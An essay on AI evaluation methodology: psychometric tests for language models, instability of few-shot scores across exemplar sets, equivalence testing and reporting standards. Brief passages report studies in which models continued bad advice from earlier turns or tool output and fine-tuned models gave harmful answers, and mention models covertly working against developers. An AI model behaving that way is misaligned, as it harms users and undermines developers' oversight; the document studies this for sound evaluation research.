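Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were almost perfectly correlated, so the questionnaire measured about two things in models, compared with five in people. Training models to follow instructions also moved their scores towards socially desirable answers.

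Models that imitate particular people come closer to the human pattern. In one comparison from *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Gemma-4-31B's answers reached configural invariance with those of the people it imitated, for all seven listed combinations of background information. Qwen 3.5 Plus usually reached it only after the researchers removed some items. However, configural invariance is the weakest level of measurement invariance and doesn't make any scores comparable.

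Sühr and colleagues argue that if a test isn't invariant between people and models, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups. A model's score of 3.5 for agreeableness then doesn't mean what a person's 3.5 means. This doesn't invalidate a test designed for models, such as a count of how often an agent lies about having finished a task, because that test doesn't compare models with people. It does have to work the same way across models and prompts, and a study that compares people with models under one prompt can't show whether it does.

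Response bias is the finding most likely to carry over to purpose-built tests, and exemplars could easily make the bias worse. Suppose the exemplars in an opinion test mostly end in agreement, and this raises *b* by half a point. The worried respondent's answers of 4 and 2 become 4.5 and 2.5, but the trait estimate, which is half the difference, is still 1. On a test with no reversed items, the same exemplars would raise the trait estimate by half a point. An honesty test in which agreement always signals dishonesty would have this flaw.

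Even a consistent score may not predict a model's behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models* gave 13 open models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The sexism task was writing reference letters for men and women, and the racism task was recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. Models that scored higher for sexism or racism tended to show less of that bias in the tasks. The correlations are uncertain because there were only 13 models, several from the same family, but nothing suggests that the questionnaires predicted behaviour. Models may learn to reject sexist statements without learning to treat men and women equally in reference letters.

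### Three readings of an unstable score

If an alignment score changes with the exemplars, a tester can conclude that the model has no stable trait, that it has a stable trait but the test measures it badly, or that the trait is a pattern of different behaviour in different contexts. Psychologists had a similar argument about people, known as the person-situation debate. In 1968, Walter Mischel pointed out that people's behaviour in one situation only weakly predicted their behaviour in another, with correlations rarely above about 0.3. Seymour Epstein replied that single acts are unreliable measures and that averages over many occasions are much more stable. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that the way a person's behaviour varies across situations is part of their personality. Two children could have the same average aggression but differ consistently if one hits back when teased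 but accepts a scolding, while the other does the opposite.

Epstein's argument has a simple mathematical form. If models' scores under any two exemplar sets correlate at *r*, the correlation between averages over two separate groups of *n* sets is

$$r_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If single sets correlate at *r* = 0.3, averages over eight sets would correlate at 0.77, so a weak correlation between single sets doesn't prove that the trait is absent. With *r* = 0.02, the averages would correlate at only 0.14. But a high correlation doesn't show that the averages reflect the right trait, since a constant response bias would also produce one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a stricter condition from earlier work, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists in the model and changes in the attribute cause changes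 in the score.

The three readings predict different results. A tester could check these predictions by running many models with several sets of examples in each of several kinds of context.

| Reading | Other exemplar sets of the same kind | Other kinds of context | Behaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable trait | Even averages over many sets disagree about which models are worse | They disagree here too | Scores don't predict it |
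| A trait, badly measured | Single sets disagree, but averages agree | Averages rank the models in much the same way | Averages predict it |
| A pattern across contexts | Averages agree within each kind of context | Rankings or gaps change, and change in the same way with new questions | Results from similar contexts predict it |

The evidence mostly suggests that models lack the stable traits that personality questionnaires are supposed to measure. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent exception. Nine recent models answered seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English, and their profiles were so repeatable that the answers revealed which model had given them. But the main runs repeated the same questions, so a stable response bias could also have made the profiles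 repeatable.

Other results from the same study fit the idea of a pattern better. Switching from English to Chinese raised some of a model's scores and lowered others, by amounts that depended on the model. Kimi-K2 gave no usable answer to 34.1% of the questions in English and 6.5% in Chinese. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 44.9% in English and 30.7% in Chinese. Shao and colleagues treat these failures to answer as part of each model's profile. Exemplars might well change how often models fail to answer, since every exemplar includes an answer.

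The idea of a badly measured trait has the least direct support so far, partly because few studies have tested it properly. It is compatible with Kamal and colleagues' finding that paraphrases and synonyms rarely change an opinion, and with the decline in response bias in better models. Tang and colleagues' prompt versions would allow a better test. If averages over 11 of the versions ranked the models in the same order as averages over the other 11, the large swings between single versions would be noise around stable differences between the models.

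Liu and colleagues tested for emergent misalignment by putting bad advice either in the model's own earlier answers or in a tool's output, and then asking the model to continue in the same style. The table shows how often its answers to new questions were misaligned.

| Subject and place of the bad advice | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, in the model's earlier answers | 52.4% | 35.2% |
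| Finance, in a tool's output | 44.8% | 1.0% |
| Sports, in the model's earlier answers | 45.7% | 19.0% |
| Sports, in a tool's output | 45.7% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed bad advice from both places, while Grok followed it almost only from its own earlier answers. This contrast appears with both subjects, which is consistent with a stable pattern. However, the evidence comes from two models and three sets of examples, and Grok's difference narrowly misses significance after correction for multiple tests. The measured rates of misalignment are also probably too low. When a person checked a sample of difficult cases, all 14 answers that the judge had flagged were misaligned, and so were 20 that it had missed.

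Models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice also tend to give more harmful answers to prompts that are closer to their training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on such data, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal representation of it was from that of the training data. The rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answer averaged −0.73. This figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the network layer that gave the best result. They found no such gradient when a prompt told the model to play an evil character, so results from fine-tuning may not carry over to examples in a prompt.

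Tang and colleagues looked for patterns in bias by having two copies of a model discuss benchmark questions. They gave one copy an identity, such as that of a Black physician, and recorded how often each copy gave up its answer for the other's. In eight million conversations, they found differences in treatment that were typical of each model and recurred across benchmarks. If these patterns also predict how models treat real users, they would be more useful than a single bias score.

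If a trait is a pattern across contexts, its average depends on how many contexts of each kind the tester includes. Grok's rate after bad financial advice would be 35% in a test that used only its own earlier answers, 1% with only tool output, and 18% with an even mixture. Running more exemplar sets would make each figure more precise but would not reduce the differences between them.

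## What a defensible report contains

A misalignment rate that depends on the mixture of contexts or the choice of exemplars means little unless the report states what they were. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the key assumptions behind their evaluations as part of any safety plan. In a few-shot test, one such assumption is that other reasonable exemplars would have led to the same conclusion.

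### Planning the run

Suppose a developer has a 1,000-item multiple-choice biology test. The developer will add stronger safeguards if its new model can score 50%, and also wants to know whether the new model is better than the old one. The safeguards decision depends on the new model's maximum performance, while the comparison is about typical performance and so needs an average over ordinary exemplars. An alignment evaluation is also usually about typical behaviour, so its prompts should resemble ordinary use, which may mean including no exemplars.

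The developer then defines which sets of examples the prompt may use. In this case, a set is any five solved questions drawn at random from a pool of 100 and placed in random order. The questions in the pool match the test in subject, difficulty and style of answer, none of them appears in the test, and all their answers are correct. Two experts check the pool before anyone sees a score.

The developer also writes down the random seeds, the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding a run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this kind of preregistration best practice. Its version goes further than most because evaluators also draft and approve the report of results before they start working with the model.

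The developer sets aside 700 items for the final run and uses the other 300 for a pilot and for tuning. In the pilot, both models answer the 300 items under eight exemplar sets, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points across sets. To reduce the exemplar error of an average score to 0.8 points, the developer needs (2.4/0.8)² = 9 sets. But eight sets give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation (the 95% interval here runs from 1.6 to 4.9 points), so the developer chooses 12.

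Skipping the pilot and borrowing the figure from an older model would be risky. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure of reliability, which included consistency between runs and resistance to rewording, improved only marginally. Those tests used agents and didn't vary exemplars, but they are a reason not to assume that a more accurate model is also more reliable.

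For the claim about maximum performance, the developer tries 30 more exemplar sets on the 300 items with the new model and keeps the best one for the final run.

### Running it and checking the marks

In the main run, both models answer the same 700 items under the same 12 sets, for a total of 16,800 answers. The developer should shuffle the order of the runs. The International Network's guide warns that providers sometimes serve a model in a degraded state, for example by changing its numerical precision. If every run with set A took place on Monday and every run with set B on Friday, a change to the model on Wednesday would look like an exemplar effect. The guide also notes that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, so it is worth repeating a few sets to see how much scores change when the exemplars stay the same.

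A defensible report then includes rescoring with a second method and a check of the answer key. The Princeton researchers found that wrong answer keys distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. In a customer-service benchmark, wrong keys made agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved with high confidence. Almost all of the agents scored better on predictability once the researchers used only verified tasks.

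Two models are far too few to test individual items for differential item functioning (DIF). The developer can still group the items by correct answer letter and check whether each group becomes easier when the last example in the prompt has the same answer letter.

The report should include the exemplar sets in their exact order, the seeds, the prompt template, the model version and provider, the scoring code, and a table with the score for every combination of model, exemplar set and item. With this table, a reader can recompute every average and look for shifts that the developer missed. The network also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, which makes it harder to pass off a tuning score as a final result.

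### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show invariance

Suppose a model answers 100 items under example sets A and B. With B, it gets 12 items wrong that it got right with A, and eight right that it got wrong. Its score drops by four points, with a standard error of about 4.5, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But the 95% interval runs from a gain of about five points to a loss of about 13, so the test was too small to detect a shift that could matter a great deal. A non-significant result therefore doesn't prove invariance, because the fewer items a test has, the more likely it is to miss a real shift.

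Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin δ, the largest shift that wouldn't matter for the decision. The starting assumption is that the true shift is at least that large, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. With a one-sided 5% test in each direction, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin:

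$$-\delta<\bar D-t\cdot SE\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar D+t\cdot SE<\delta$$

Here $\bar D$ is the observed difference in average scores, *SE* is its standard error, and *t* is the usual multiplier for a one-sided 5% test.

For example, a developer may want to replace a pool of exemplars that has leaked into training data, but keep comparing new results with old ones. It decides in advance that a shift of less than two points wouldn't matter. It then runs one model on the same items with several sets from each pool. The average scores differ by 0.6 points, and the standard deviation across sets is two points in both pools. The table shows how the conclusion would depend on the number of sets if these figures stayed the same.

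| Sets from each pool | Standard error | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test | Equivalence within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 points | −2.9 to 4.1 | Not significant | Not shown |
| 10 | 0.9 points | −1.0 to 2.2 | Not significant | Not shown |
| 20 | 0.6 points | −0.5 to 1.7 | Not significant | Shown |

The ordinary test gives the same result each time, although the evidence for equivalence is very weak with three sets and fairly good with 20. Even if the two pools were equal, a comparison using ten sets from each would pass the equivalence test only about 40% of the time, compared with about 85% for 20 sets. An evaluator who hopes to show equivalence therefore has to plan for enough sets.

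The margin has to be fixed beforehand because it is easy to adjust afterwards. With ten sets, a margin of 2.5 points would have changed the result from a fail to a pass.

Passing the test shows only that one model's average score on these items hardly depends on the pool of examples. Another model may react differently, and some items may have become easier while others became harder. To claim that the gap between two models is also the same across pools, the developer has to run both models and apply the test to the gap.

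### Which claims the evidence supports

| Evidence | What the report may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one exemplar set | The model's score with that set | Its score with other sets |
| Two models, one shared set | Which model did better with that set | Which model is better in general |
| Two models, several random sets, and a gap whose interval excludes zero | Which model does better on average with exemplars from that pool | That either model is above or below a fixed mark |
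| One model, several random sets, and an upper bound below the mark | That the model's average with ordinary exemplars is below the mark | That no exemplars would take it above the mark |
| The best prompt from a search, with an upper bound below the mark on unused items | That a search of this size found no prompt that reaches the mark | That the model lacks the capability |
| No significant difference between two conditions | That the test found no difference, with the interval stated | That the conditions are equivalent |
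| Equivalence within a margin fixed beforehand | That the average is the same under both conditions, to within the margin | That single items or other models behave the same way |

Rankings and threshold claims need separate evidence. A new exemplar set can shift every model's score equally, which preserves the ranking but can move some models across the threshold. Two models can also stay well below the threshold under every set while their order changes from one set to the next.

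A report on an alignment evaluation also has to state what kind of context its claim covers. An average over 12 sets of neutral examples supports a claim about neutral prompts, but it is poor evidence about how the model behaves in a conversation where it has already given bad advice.

### A sample results paragraph

The developer with the biology test could report its results like this. The figures are invented but consistent with the pilot.

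> The new model answered 43.1% of 700 held-out items correctly, averaged over 12 random sets of five exemplars. Its score ranged from 39.6% to 46.7% across sets, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the average is 46.4%, which allows for the choice of both items and exemplars. On the same items and sets, the new model averaged 4.7 points more than the old one (95% interval 1.4 to 8.0) and scored higher with 11 of the 12 sets. A search over 30 other sets, on 300 separate items, found one with which the new model scored 48.0%. With that set, it scored 46.0% on the held-out items, with an upper bound of 49.1%. The parser found no answer in 0.4% of outputs, and a second scoring method changed each model's average by at most 0.3 points. The new model scored 1.1 points higher on items whose correct letter matched the last exemplar's (95% interval −0.6 to 2.8),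 so a small label bias remains possible. With exemplars from this pool, the new model is better than the old one and its average is below the 50% mark. The search found no prompt that reaches the mark, but a longer search might.

The best set of examples led the average by about five points on the items used to select it but by only about three on new items, so some of the lead was luck. The paragraph also gives readers enough information to disagree with the developer. Without other evidence, the chance that the best set's true score is above 50% is about 1.7%. A reader who considers a missed danger 19 times as bad as a false alarm would accept the decision not to add safeguards, but one who considers it 99 times as bad would want them.

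### What current guidance asks for

No current guidance on these questions seems to require all of this. The closest is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, AI 800-2 came out on January 30, 2026 as an initial public draft of voluntary practices, with comments open until March 31. It still appears to be a draft, and the international guide of July 2026 links to the January version.

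In passages quoted in the Princeton comment, the draft discusses sensitivity analyses and warns that a statistical analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format, even though they "may introduce random or systematic variations". Its reporting guidance is to qualify claims and consider publishing item-level results as well as averages, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

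An evaluator could follow this advice by running one exemplar set and adding a sentence about prompt sensitivity. The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further and ask for repeated runs (they used five per task), tests with reworded instructions that mean the same thing, and reports of how much the results changed. Their comment concentrates on wording, data formats and technical faults, but the same approach would work for exemplars.

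The draft NIST AI 200-2 is broader. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment to suit an organization's own goals. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts the organization wants to measure. NIST announced the draft in August in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and took comments until October 6. The announcement contains no requirement about prompt variation, though an organization could presumably make a second exemplar condition one of its events.

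In November, NIST also opened for comment a draft on uplift studies, which measure how much a system helps people do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives a comment deadline of February 22. When participants in these studies write their own prompts, variation between prompts is part of what the study measures, so there is less need to standardize the prompts.

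According to the international guide, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements are general, but exemplars affect each of them. A comparison lacks internal validity if one model looks better only because the exemplars suit it. A test lacks external validity if its score depends on exemplars that real users wouldn't have. Reproducibility is the easiest to satisfy, since a fixed seed and a published prompt are enough. It is no evidence of the other two, because another laboratory can exactly reproduce a score that is unrepresentative.

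The international guide is the most detailed about prompts. Besides its rules on tuning, it recommends that evaluators record prompt templates and choose between average and worst-case statistics based on the test's purpose. It gives no separate advice on exemplars. It also doesn't cover the interpretation of results or any evaluations of how models tend to behave, so it has no equivalent of the table of permitted claims.

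Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers part of that gap, with recommendations on designing, running and reporting evaluations of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. It describes such an evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing "given a specific input". Exemplars are part of that input, so the definition fits a claim about one exemplar condition, but it doesn't specify how far the verdict should hold when the input changes. Anthropic also explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. If those evaluations use exemplars, the score difference needs to hold across several exemplar sets to support such a claim.

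### The objection of cost

The full plan for the biology test requires 31,300 answers, about 22 times as many as running each model once on the 700 items. Whether this is a serious objection depends on the cost per answer. At one cent each, the plan costs $313 instead of $14, which is trivial for a developer deciding whether to release a model. If each item is a long agent task that costs $20, the plan costs $626,000 instead of $28,000.

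An evaluator can often spend much less by matching the design to the claim. If a model scores 20% and the threshold is 50%, the model is six standard deviations below the threshold even if changing the exemplars shifts scores with a standard deviation of five points. One exemplar set and a small pilot are then enough to support a claim about typical performance, as long as someone checks that a broken parser didn't cause the low score. The money saved is better spent on models that are within a few points of a threshold or nearly tied with each other.

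After a crossed pilot, drawing fresh exemplars for every item in the main run also saves a lot of money. It may be best to drop exemplars for models that don't need them. The evaluator then no longer has to worry about their choice, order and labels, though the wording of the instruction still matters.

The international network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice and which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. A reasonable answer is to narrow the claim before dropping checks. An evaluator who can afford only one exemplar set can still publish a sound result about that set and save the outputs so that others can rescore them.

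### The objection of sensitive items

Some test items are dangerous to publish, such as questions about how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Publication can also spoil a harmless item, because later models may train on it. But a developer can publish most of what a reader needs without the text of the items. It can replace each item with a random number and publish the table of marks, the correct letters and the scores for each set. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the items and exemplars, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. An auditor who later sees the originals can then confirm that the developer didn't swap them after the results came in.

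The exemplars are often easier to release than the items. If the exemplar pool has the same format and difficulty as the items but covers harmless biology, the developer can publish it in full. But future models may then train on the exemplars, so the developer will eventually need a new pool and an equivalence test to connect it to the old one.

Outside evaluators can check information that a company can't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't share some safety information publicly because it could help malicious actors. Anthropic has instead started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

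Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that such evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims and report the outcome publicly. Apollo is concerned with models that covertly work against their developers, but the idea suits few-shot scores because a good claim about exemplars gives a prediction that can be tested. In the sample paragraph, the average of 43.1% and the standard deviation of 2.2 points imply that a 13th random set should score between about 38% and 48% on the same items. An evaluator with access to the items can test this by drawing a new set. A score of 52% would be strong evidence of a problem with the developer's sets, scoring or description of the pool.

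Another option is for a neutral body to hold the items. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST program that tests models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Keeping the items secret prevents leaks, but it also stops anyone else from running a second exemplar set. If such a program uses exemplars, it has to run several sets itself and publish how much the scores varied.
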